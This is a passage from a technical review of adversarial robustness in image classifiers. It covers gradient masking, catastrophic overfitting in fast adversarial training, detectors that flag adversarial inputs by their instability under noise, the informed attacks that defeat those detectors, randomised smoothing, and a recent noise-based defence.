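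A defence can also obstruct attacks by running a long computation on the image, such as an optimisation loop that searches for a cleaner version. Differentiating through every step is like differentiating through a very deep network, so the gradients may vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues avoid differentiating through the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged. They write the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and always produces such an image, and optimise z.

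Defences that use diffusion models, which remove noise from an image in many steps, are also hard to test. Guesmi and Shafique could not combine BPDA and EOT to attack one such defence, DiffPure, because the calculation needed too much memory, so their results do not show whether it withstands the combined attack. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes research that found incorrect gradients in this kind of defence and showed how to compute them correctly.

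### Sharp curvature and catastrophic overfitting

Networks can learn to mask their gradients during adversarial training. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2017) found that the loss curves sharply close to the data in networks trained on one-step attacks. The gradient at an image then points towards a change that does not fool the network, but another network's gradient can reveal a change that does.

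Suppose, as an illustration not taken from the published studies, that the loss at the input has a slope of 1 and a curvature of −20 along the FGSM direction. A step of length 0.1 changes the loss by 0.1 − ½ · 20 · 0.1² = 0, so the attack does not raise the loss. Training on FGSM examples favors a low loss at exactly that point, which the network can reach by bending the loss surface along this one direction, without moving the decision boundary farther away.

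*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) followed this process during training. At first, FGSM raised the loss about as much as PGD did. Later, FGSM raised the loss much less than PGD, and plots of the loss showed sharp curvature near the data. Networks trained with PGD had no such curvature at either stage.

When this change happens abruptly, researchers call it catastrophic overfitting. The network loses nearly all its resistance to PGD while still resisting FGSM. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) describes it as a central obstacle to fast adversarial training, which uses one-step attacks to save time. It can be unpredictable. In a control experiment in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), the same training recipe failed for one of three random seeds.

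Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in detail for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255. In one epoch, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%. A second training run, with networks saved every 100 batches, showed how quickly the change began:

| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
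| Accuracy on natural images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Accuracy on natural images rose during the collapse, so it gave no warning. The cosine, which Pan measured every 50 batches, gave a short warning by falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD dropped.

A weak multi-step attack can also miss the collapse. Accuracy measured using PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, while the network failed against the ten-step attack. Three such steps can change a pixel by at most 6/255 from its value at the start of the attack, so the shorter distance explains part of the difference.

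Pan attributes the collapse to a drift in the network's weights that barely affects the training loss. Moving the weights in a straight line from a running average of their earlier values to their values after the collapse changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the network's robustness, so minimizing the loss does little to reverse the drift. Resetting the weights to their running average whenever robustness dropped prevented lasting collapse in a training method designed for this purpose, but not in ordinary FGSM training.

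This explains why training fails to correct the problem, but other accounts focus on what the network learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) argues that the network learns to treat the perturbation as a trigger, like a pattern planted in the training data in a backdoor attack. Both accounts are compatible with the sharp curvature of the resulting loss surface. Several remedies target that surface directly, by keeping gradients aligned across a neighbourhood or by penalising departures from local linearity.

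### How common masking was in published defences

Athalye and colleagues call gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" when it follows necessarily from a defence's design rather than being learned by the network. They examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues' new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits each paper had set.

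Five of the seven defences had an accuracy of 5% or less under the new attacks, and a sixth had 9%. These figures are for the defences without any adversarial training that their inventors had combined with them. The seventh, tested on MNIST, kept an accuracy of 55%. Its principle offered no protection in theory, but implementation flaws stopped the theoretically optimal attack from working.

The two papers without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' method had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and a variant had 15% at about half that limit. The most successful of the surveyed defences on CIFAR-10 left the gradients usable. The survey covers only one conference, so it doesn't measure how common masking is today.

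### Warning signs

Comparing attacks can expose masking without studying the gradient directly. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking, and in each, a strong attack does worse than it should.

A black-box or transferred attack should not beat a white-box one, because the white-box attacker has more information. Hyperprior failed this test. At ε = 4/255, adversarial examples made on the classifier alone, without the compression, reduced accuracy to 48.76%, while the white-box attack left it at 78.84%.

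A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness. The inventors of k-winners-take-all used transfer attacks to argue that their defence worked. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claimed accuracy below about 50%. Attacks that query the target directly are stronger, but *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) notes that they need a lot of computing time and depend heavily on their settings.

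A one-step attack should not beat a multi-step one, and if it does, the multi-step attack has probably become stuck. This test does not reveal catastrophic overfitting, because in that case the multi-step attack works far better than the one-step attack. A researcher who tested such a network only with FGSM, a one-step attack, would see misleadingly high accuracy.

This sign can also appear without gradient masking when an attack's objective differs from the score used to judge it. Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, attacked an object detector built from spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses. Ten steps of PGD reduced its accuracy score by 92.0%, and a stronger 100-step attack reduced it by 89.4%. Both attacks were designed to lower the detector's confidence, and the stronger one did this better, removing 89.0% of the detections compared with 29.0% for the weaker one.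 Kang and Baek argue from this and other tests that the gradients were informative.

Attack success should also rise with ε, because a larger limit allows every change that a smaller one does. With no limit, an attack should always succeed. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker allowed to change each one by up to 0.5 can turn every image into the same plain grey, and the network must then give them all the same label.

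The ballot classifiers were an exception to this rule. The table gives their accuracy under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the usual cross-entropy loss and with the logit difference. "Clear marks" and "ambiguous marks" describe the training images. All test images had clear marks.

| Network and loss | ε = 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, ambiguous marks, cross-entropy | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
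| ResNet-20, ambiguous marks, logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, ambiguous marks, cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, ambiguous marks, logit difference | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, clear marks, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, clear marks, logit difference | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |

A real worst-case test could not produce the results at 255/255, because an attacker with that much freedom could replace a marked bubble with a blank one. The VGG-16 results also show why it is necessary to test several values of ε. With limits up to 64/255, accuracy under the cross-entropy attack fell steadily to zero, with no sign of a problem.

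The remaining sign of gradient masking is that random sampling, for example of 100,000 changes, finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack such as PGD finds none. The gradient is then almost certainly misleading. If random sampling also finds none, that means little, because ordinary networks also withstand most random noise.

### Testing the gradient directly

A local-linearity check asks how well the gradient predicts the loss within the region that an attack can reach. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) uses the largest prediction error in that region:

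γ(ε; x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x) |

Here ℓ is the loss. The definition implies that no allowed change δ can raise the loss by more than |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + γ. A small gradient therefore protects the image if γ is small too. In the paper, networks trained to keep γ low were less prone to gradient obfuscation than other networks, and their accuracy fell more gradually than that of adversarially trained networks as the attacks grew stronger.

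A check of how closely the loss follows its linear prediction must cover the full attack distance. Suppose the correct class leads by 10 logits, and the lead falls by 1 per unit of distance. Within a radius of 1, the loss differs from the linear prediction by only about 0.00003. Within a radius of 12, which extends past the decision boundary, the largest error is about 2.1. A short-range test would make this network seem smooth, when the loss is nearly flat there only because the network is confident.

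Finding γ is also a maximisation problem, so if researchers solve it by following gradients, masking can hide the largest error just as it hides adversarial examples. A low γ is not enough on its own, because a loss surface can be nearly linear and still steep.

A finite-difference check measures the change in loss over a short step and compares it with the change predicted from the gradient. Guesmi and Shafique applied this check to their own defence, DRIFT, which places small trained filters in front of a classifier and uses them at random. Training makes the gradients through different filters differ, so an attacker who averages them gets a weak signal. Guesmi and Shafique argue that DRIFT does not mask gradients, because the filters are differentiable and the gradients do not disappear.

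For a vision transformer on ImageNet, the gradient had a median length of 1.67. In ten random directions per image, with steps of length 0.01 or less, the median difference between the slope predicted by the gradient and the measured slope was between 0.005 and 0.008. This was interpreted as a sign that the gradients were informative.

However, a gradient of length 1.67 in 150,528 dimensions has a typical slope of only about 0.003 along a random direction, so the reported error of 0.005 was larger than the slope being checked. Part of the error may come from BPDA, because the calculation treated the filters as if they left the image unchanged. A test along the gradient itself would be more useful, since the predicted slope there is 1.67 and an error of 0.005 would be negligible.

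Guesmi and Shafique also plotted the loss along two random directions and found a smooth, nearly flat surface. But the plot extends only 3/255, or about 0.012, in each direction. An attack that changes every value in the image by 4/255 moves it a distance of about 6.1, roughly 500 times as far. Even vulnerable networks also tend to look smooth in random directions, as Yu and colleagues' plots of CIFAR-10 networks showed.

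The attack results are better evidence that DRIFT's gradients contain useful information. On ResNet-v2, PGD reduced accuracy to 53.8% when it differentiated through the filters and to 60.2% when it used the BPDA approximation. Against Hyperprior, the approximation was far more effective than the true gradient. These results do not rule out a stronger attack on DRIFT, especially since the defence is designed to make averaged gradients less useful.

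Räber and colleagues combined several checks on CRDR, a compression model that reconstructs realistic detail. At ε = 4/255, accuracy fell from 36.1% with 10 attack steps to 20.8% with 100 and 19.2% with 400. At ε = 16/255, 400 steps reduced it to 1.3%. They conclude that the accuracy remaining at smaller limits is more likely to reflect real robustness. But the same pattern could appear if the gradient were only partly useful and the attack needed a larger perturbation to succeed.

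Plots of the loss suggest that CRDR masks gradients to some extent. With CRDR, the loss around an image varied about six times as much as with the classifier alone, and its surface was visibly spiky. The evaluation did not average gradients over random noise, on the grounds that the defence has no randomness. But k-winners-take-all has no randomness either, and averaging over a neighbourhood defeated it, so the same attack would be a valuable test of CRDR.

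### Masking and real smoothness

A smooth network can also have a small loss gradient at the image, but unlike a masked network, its margin changes slowly across the whole region an attack can reach. Different search methods therefore arrive at similar results. Multi-step attacks do slightly better than one-step attacks, further steps add little, and gradient-free attacks do no better.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found little sign of gradient masking in the networks they trained for low curvature. They compared PGD with SPSA, a gradient-free attack, on overall accuracy and on the margin each attack reached for each of 1,000 images. The margins were similar for all but a few images. If the gradients had been misleading, SPSA should have found many adversarial examples that PGD missed.

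Masking and genuine robustness can occur in the same network. The ballot ResNet-20 trained on clear marks had zero gradients for every clear test image, so the ordinary attack could not measure its robustness. The logit attack, which avoided the zero gradients, failed on every image at ε = 8/255 and succeeded on 0.5% at 16/255. At 64/255 it succeeded on half the images, while accuracy under the ordinary attack was still 100%.

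## Detecting and undoing attacks by their instability

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and detect adversarial examples by their instability. If an input's logits shift unusually under noise, or a second attack changes its label unusually quickly, the defence rejects the input or tries to recover the original label. Several of these defences caught nearly all adversarial examples from attackers who did not know about the defence, but attackers who knew about it reduced detection to almost zero.

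### The log-odds test

Roth and colleagues had found that noise moved the logits of their PGD examples towards the original class, usually without restoring the label. They built a detector that measures this movement through log-odds, which here means the difference between two logits:

1. The network classifies the input. For every class z other than the predicted class y, the detector computes the logit of z minus the logit of y.
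2. It adds noise to the input many times and averages the change in each difference.
3. It subtracts the average change for natural images of class y and divides by the standard deviation.
4. It flags the input if the result for any class z exceeds a threshold for that pair of classes.

The third step is necessary because noise normally affects some pairs of classes more than others. In an invented example, the network labels an input "truck". For natural images of trucks, noise raises the cat logit relative to the truck logit by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the rise for this input is 3.1, the standardised change is 6.5. This is far above any threshold set to accept almost all natural trucks, so the detector flags the input and suggests "cat" as its original label.

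Roth and colleagues explain the direction of the shift by the shape of the region around a PGD example, which is cone-like and has the original class on both sides. An adversarial example is also much closer to the natural image it was made from than to any other. For PGD with a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the distance to the original was on average 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image in the data set. Noise is therefore more likely to shift the prediction towards the original class than towards an unrelated one.

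On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 99.1% of PGD examples and 0.2% of natural images for a WideResNet. For two smaller networks, it flagged 95.0% and 93.8% of PGD examples, with false-alarm rates of 0.8% and 1.4%. The detection rate was at least 99.6% on five ImageNet networks. A second classifier, trained on the standardised changes, then predicted the original labels. With this correction, the WideResNet labelled 92.7% of PGD examples correctly, compared with 55.2% for an adversarially trained version of the same network.

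That comparison favours the detector, because the attack was not designed to evade it. Roth and colleagues also ran PGD on the average loss over 100 noisy copies of the input, to produce examples that tolerate noise. The detection rate fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% false alarms, and accuracy after correction fell to 56.0%. They concluded that the defence still worked well against an informed attacker.

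### Testing distance as well as noise tolerance

An adversarial example can tolerate more noise if it lies farther past the decision boundary. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, tried to catch such examples with a second test. Their detector first adds Gaussian noise to the input and measures the total change in the class probabilities. It then attacks the input and counts the gradient steps needed to change its label, once toward a chosen class and once toward any other class. It rejects the input if the probabilities change too much or either attack takes too many steps.

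Natural images usually pass both tests because random noise rarely pushes them across the decision boundary, even though it is close. Thousands of noisy copies of an image keep its original label, even when an attack can change that label with a small perturbation found in a few steps.

Yu and colleagues expected an adversarial example to fail at least one test. On ImageNet, ordinary attacks produced examples close to the decision boundary, and the model's output on them changed too much under noise. When the attack also optimised for noise tolerance, its examples began to pass the noise test after about 100 attack steps, but at the same point they began to need more steps to reach another class.

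The table gives detection rates for a ResNet-101 on ImageNet under an attack designed to pass all the tests. The learning rate controls how far the attack moves at each step. Every column has a false-alarm rate of 20%.

| Attacker's learning rate | Noise test alone | Steps to a chosen class alone | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
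| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

As the attack got better at passing the noise test, it did worse on the step test. At worst, the combined detector caught 49.0% of adversarial images, while feature squeezing, an earlier detector, caught at most 0.3% under comparable attacks. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to visibly distort some images.

Even so, the detector missed about half of the adversarial examples while rejecting one natural image in five. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, its worst detection rate was 26.4%. Checking a natural image took about five seconds, most of it spent counting attack steps.

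Results on CIFAR-10 were weaker, with a worst-case detection rate of 37.4% at the same 20% false-alarm rate. Yu and colleagues pointed out that both of their assumptions fit CIFAR-10 poorly. The CIFAR-10 network tolerated noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the ImageNet network, and natural images in a lower-dimensional space tend to be relatively farther from the boundary. They recommended using the detector only where both assumptions hold.

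### Attacking an input a second time

*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) describes a 2021 detector called "attack as defense". Like Yu and colleagues' step test, it counts the steps a second attack needs to change an input's label, but it flags inputs that need unusually few steps rather than unusually many. It judges the count against those for known natural and adversarial inputs. This should catch minimum-norm examples, which are closer to the decision boundary than natural images are, while Yu and colleagues' test catches examples that have moved unusually far past the boundary. An adversarial example at an ordinary distance from the boundary could go undetected by both.

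Morimoto and colleagues use a second attack to recover the original label. Their method assumes that a separate detector has already identified the input as adversarial. It moves the input to lower the network's confidence in the current label, stops when the label changes, and reports the new label. In a linear model with two classes, the gradient points straight back across the boundary, so the method always recovers the original class.

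They tested it on untargeted examples from seven attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 examples for each combination. It recovered at least 91% of the labels in every case, even for attacks that use no gradients. The second attack could also use a different algorithm from the first.

C&W changed CIFAR-10 images by an average ℓ2 distance of 0.157, but a second attack with DeepFool restored their original labels by moving them only about 0.0003. These examples were almost exactly on the decision boundary, which is the easiest case for correcting labels this way.

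The second attack can recover the original label without reversing the first. For C&W on CIFAR-10, the correction pointed almost exactly opposite to the original change, with a cosine of 0.98. For LocalSearch, an attack that changes a few pixels without using gradients, the cosine was 0.008, but the method recovered 91.3% of the original labels. Morimoto and colleagues suggest that this can happen where the adversarial region protrudes into the original class, so the original class is nearby in several directions.

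Targeted examples can be much harder to correct. In the next test, the attacker targeted the class the network had originally ranked second, third, fourth or fifth. The table compares FGSM with its iterative form, BIM, on CIFAR-10, using DeepFool as the second attack.

| Original rank of the adversarial class | Average ℓ2 change, FGSM | Labels recovered, FGSM | Average ℓ2 change, BIM | Labels recovered, BIM |
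|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1.06 | 96.6% | 0.27 | 99.4% |
| Third | 6.08 | 27.1% | 0.35 | 93.6% |
| Fourth | 8.55 | 15.3% | 0.40 | 90.1% |
| Fifth | 9.18 | 12.2% | 0.44 | 84.7% |

FGSM moves in a straight line until it reaches the chosen class, and often ends far from the original image. A third class may then lie between the example and its original class, or the nearest boundary may lead to a different class. Morimoto and colleagues found that label recovery failed in both ways. The results suggest that an attacker could defeat it by choosing an unlikely class and moving well inside it.

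The method also depends heavily on the detector that precedes it. The second attack continues until the label changes, so if the detector wrongly flags a correctly labelled natural image, a successful attack always gives that image a wrong label. A detector with a 20% false alarm rate would make this defence mislabel many natural images even when nobody was attacking.

### Results against informed attackers

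Tramèr and colleagues showed that Roth and colleagues' informed attack changed only one of the two properties the detector measures. It made adversarial examples more tolerant of noise (a smaller s₁) but left their confidence (s₂) abnormally high.

Once the attack made its examples' logits match those of natural images, the detector caught only 17% of them. A version with ten sources of noise caught just 10%, because the additional tests required looser thresholds to keep false alarms down. When the attack also made the examples as tolerant of noise as natural images, detection fell to 0%. All these examples still fooled the classifier within the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

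Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently reached almost the same result. They also built a stronger detector by training a small network on the logits before and after adding noise. The table gives detection rates for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 at one of the noise levels they tested, with a 5% false alarm rate.

| Attack | Log-odds test | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
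| No attempt to evade detection | 99.9% | 100% |
| Loss averaged over noise | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| Logits matched to natural images | 2.2% | 1.6% |

Flagging 5% of all inputs at random would have caught more of the matched examples. The trained detector did much better than the log-odds test against the second attack, so the logits still contained signs of manipulation that the simpler test missed, and matching removed those signs too.

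Training the detector on the matched examples raised detection of such examples to 62.7%, but detection fell to 1.7% when the attacker took the new detector into account. After 25 rounds of training on fresh attacks, the detector caught 83.1% of such examples, but 2.9% when the attacker took the updated detector into account.

Hosseini and colleagues found that the matched examples did not have the cone-like surroundings of ordinary adversarial examples. As noise increased, the original class never became the most probable on average. Standard attacks therefore commonly stop at points surrounded by such a cone, but the same network also has adversarial examples without one.

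Tramèr and colleagues also defeated the detector that combined noise tolerance with the number of attack steps. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial examples. The researchers used the same perturbation limits as the original evaluation.

The two tests conflict less than Yu and colleagues believed. An adversarial example on the decision boundary fails one test because it is too sensitive to noise, and an example far beyond the boundary fails the other because it needs too many steps to leave its class. Tramèr and colleagues found that points between the natural image and a confident adversarial example often pass both tests. Yu and colleagues' attack probably missed these points because it tried to optimise four objectives at once.

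Such points can be within an attack's reach, according to a rough calculation that is not from the published studies. Roth and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.27 from natural CIFAR-10 images to the nearest boundary. If the boundary is roughly flat, an attack that continues 0.27 past it ends as far from the boundary as the natural image was, after a total change of 0.54. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 permits an ℓ2 change of up to 1.74. At a depth of 0.27, noise with σ = 0.03 would restore almost no labels, even if the boundary bends as much as estimated earlier from the recovery rates.

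Another weakness of the step test was that its attack took steps proportional to the loss gradient, without normalising the gradient or taking its sign. Because the loss gradient shrinks as confidence grows, the step count partly measured confidence instead of distance. This also explains why one of the tests failed on CIFAR-10, where Yu and colleagues found that very confident natural images needed too many steps. Tramèr and colleagues think standard steps would probably have made the defence more effective, but they did not test this.

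They also did not test the log-odds detector on an adversarially trained network. Earlier research had found it difficult to match another class's logits on such networks, so their attack might fail there. But adversarial training also flattens the boundary, which could weaken the signal the detector uses.

### Closing the recovery window

Defences that add noise or compress the image, without trying to detect attacks, have a similar weakness, because a strong enough attack closes the recovery window. In Dziedzic and Krishnan's ImageNet example, the attack's changes to the image were still imperceptible when the window closed. The attacker did not need to know which defence was in use, because any noise strong enough to undo the attack would also make the network mislabel the image.

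Dziedzic and Krishnan then tested attackers who expect a distortion but do not know which one. They made C&W examples designed to survive one distortion and tested them on a ResNet-18 that used another. The attack accounted for the distortion in only one adaptive step. The table gives the network's CIFAR-10 accuracy for some of the combinations.

| Distortion the attacker expected | Frequency compression | Colour-depth reduction | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Laplace noise |
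|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.3% | 93.0% | 92.5% | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Frequency compression | 0.2% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 4.5% | 48.7% | 51.5% | 61.8% | 60.2% |
| Uniform noise | 3.5% | 30.3% | 30.2% | 48.1% | 51.6% |
| Laplace noise | 3.1% | 23.4% | 23.8% | 39.2% | 46.7% |

The other columns give the distortion the defender actually used. Examples made to survive Laplace noise reduced accuracy the most under all three kinds of noise. Under Gaussian noise, they reduced accuracy to 23.8%, compared with 51.5% for examples made to survive Gaussian noise.

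The strength of the expected noise probably matters more than its type. Laplace noise lowered accuracy on natural images the most, which suggests it was the strongest of the three at these settings. An example that survives Laplace noise should usually survive weaker noise too. Dziedzic and Krishnan give the same reason for the advantage of uniform over Gaussian noise. Frequency compression barely changed the network's accuracy on natural images, and examples made for it transferred poorly to the other defences.

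On ImageNet, adversarial examples made for Laplace noise reduced accuracy to 29.8% under Gaussian noise and 50.0% under Laplace noise. Accuracy stayed above zero partly because the attack had a limited number of adaptive steps. With unlimited steps, Dziedzic and Krishnan could reduce it to zero.

### Training with the noise

A network trained with noise can tolerate much more of it afterwards. Dziedzic and Krishnan tested this by adding random noise to the parameters of a CIFAR-10 network. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 did not improve robustness, and a standard deviation of 0.02 reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to chance. After training with the noise, the network could tolerate a standard deviation of 0.07 and resisted attacks better, but it lost some accuracy on natural images.

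Adding noise to the image and the network's internal features worked better than adding it to the network's parameters. RobustNet, an earlier defence, adds noise before every convolutional layer during training and use. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that adding noise only to the first layer, or only to the internal layers, gave less protection than adding it to both. They suggest that features can tolerate more noise than parameters because features vary more.

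The informed attacks on RobustNet could probably have been stronger. Averaging gradients over ten noise draws lowered its accuracy by about ten percentage points more than standard PGD did, though the gains shrank with more draws. Dziedzic and Krishnan conclude that the random layers partly mask the gradients. Some of the measured robustness may therefore come from the difficulty of finding adversarial examples.

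RobustNet resisted C&W better than adversarial training did, but adversarial training was better against PGD, the attack used to train it. Combining the two gave better results than either alone on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. In most tests, the combination also outperformed an earlier method that adds noise to the parameters during adversarial training. Unlike the detectors, these defences change how the network responds to inputs near natural images, so they can work even if adversarial examples are no more fragile than other inputs.

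### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also relies on the network's tolerance of noise, but gives a mathematical guarantee. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Suppose that Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ leaves the network predicting one label with probability p, where p is greater than one half. No change with an ℓ2 length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

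can then alter the most probable label, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Dziedzic and Krishnan list the work of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter on this method in 2019 among the noise defences with proven guarantees.

Moving the image also moves the centre of the noise, which can make the label less probable. The proof considers the worst case, in which the region with that label has a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. After a move of length r, the label has a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which exceeds one half as long as r is less than R. The formula for R is the same one that Ford and colleagues used to estimate the distance to a flat boundary. For the smoothed classifier, R is a guaranteed minimum distance to a boundary of any shape.

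The guarantee depends only on how the network labels noisy copies of the natural image, so it holds even if adversarial examples are not fragile. It covers every change within R, however the attacker finds it. An attacker can succeed only with a longer change, or with an image whose guaranteed radius is too small.

With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.23. Covering the full 1.74 that an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows would require σ = 0.75 at the same p, and noise that strong would hide much of the picture. Larger guarantees therefore require networks that can classify very noisy images, so training with noise matters here too.

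The defender has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. If 1,000 copies all receive the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of at most 2.46σ. More copies allow a larger radius but take more computing time.

Dziedzic and Krishnan tested the same voting rule with up to 128 noisy copies, and informed attacks could still defeat it. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only changes up to a certain length. With σ = 0.03 and p = 0.99, that length is 0.07, less than half the average C&W change in Morimoto and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests.

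### A noise defence from November 2026

Noise defences have continued to improve on standard tests. *DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) starts with an adversarially trained network, freezes its weights, and adds small trainable functions before its activation units. It trains these functions on adversarial examples with added Gaussian noise. After training, it adds a filter that smooths the noisy image while preserving edges. The deployed network adds fresh noise each time it runs and makes a single prediction.

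The table gives results for a WideResNet-28-4 on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. For the random versions, Ye and colleagues used AutoAttack's settings for randomised models.

| Version | Natural images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original adversarially trained network (TRADES) | 82.2% | 47.0% |
| DIGN without the filter | 83.0% | 70.0% |
| DIGN without the filter, noise removed after training | 81.9% | 37.4% |
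| Full DIGN | 82.3% | 76.1% |

Adding noise to the original network without further training lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack to 39.0%. Training the new functions without noise gave 45.5%, also below the original network's accuracy. The improvement therefore requires both noise and training that adapts the network to it. Because the network trained without noise is more vulnerable than the original, DIGN has not simply moved the decision boundary farther from the images.

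Ye and colleagues compared input gradients at the same image under different noise draws. Without the filter, the average absolute cosine between two gradients was 0.020, compared with 0.429 when they added noise to the original network. Random directions in 3,072 dimensions would give about 0.014. Knowing a direction that raises the loss for one noise draw therefore helps very little in finding one for the next.

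This could be real protection, because the attacker has to choose one change that works across many draws. If the gradients share only a weak common direction, then to first order no single small change can raise the average loss much. But a weak common direction is also hard to find, so an attack may fail even though a successful change exists.

The published cosines give a rough estimate of how hard the search is. The average signed cosine was 0.00095. If the gradients have similar lengths, an attack must average about 1,050 draws to make the random error as small as the common gradient. With 20 draws, the error is about seven times as long as the common gradient. An attack can partly average out these errors over many steps, but the estimate suggests that small samples give poor directions.

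More draws strengthened the attack. Without the filter, accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 74.9% with five draws per step to 70.3% with 20 and 68.7% with 30. With the filter, it fell only from 80.5% with five draws to 79.7% with 30. The filter may make the classifier more robust, or it may make useful gradients even harder to estimate.

The full defence had similar accuracy under AutoAttack and two other attacks. Accuracy was 75.7% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and 75.8% under an attack that approximated the filter's gradient. This is evidence against the explanation that AutoAttack's gradients simply failed. But Square Attack computed each score by averaging only 20 predictions, so noise could have hindered it too.

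DIGN gives no certified guarantee, because Ye and colleagues evaluate single random predictions instead of a vote over many. Its accuracy is also averaged over noise draws, so an image that the network mislabels in 5% of draws barely lowers it. But an attacker who could submit that image 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong label.

A stronger test would average the full defence's gradients over at least 1,000 draws per step, far fewer than the 20,000 used in the attack that broke k-winners-take-all.
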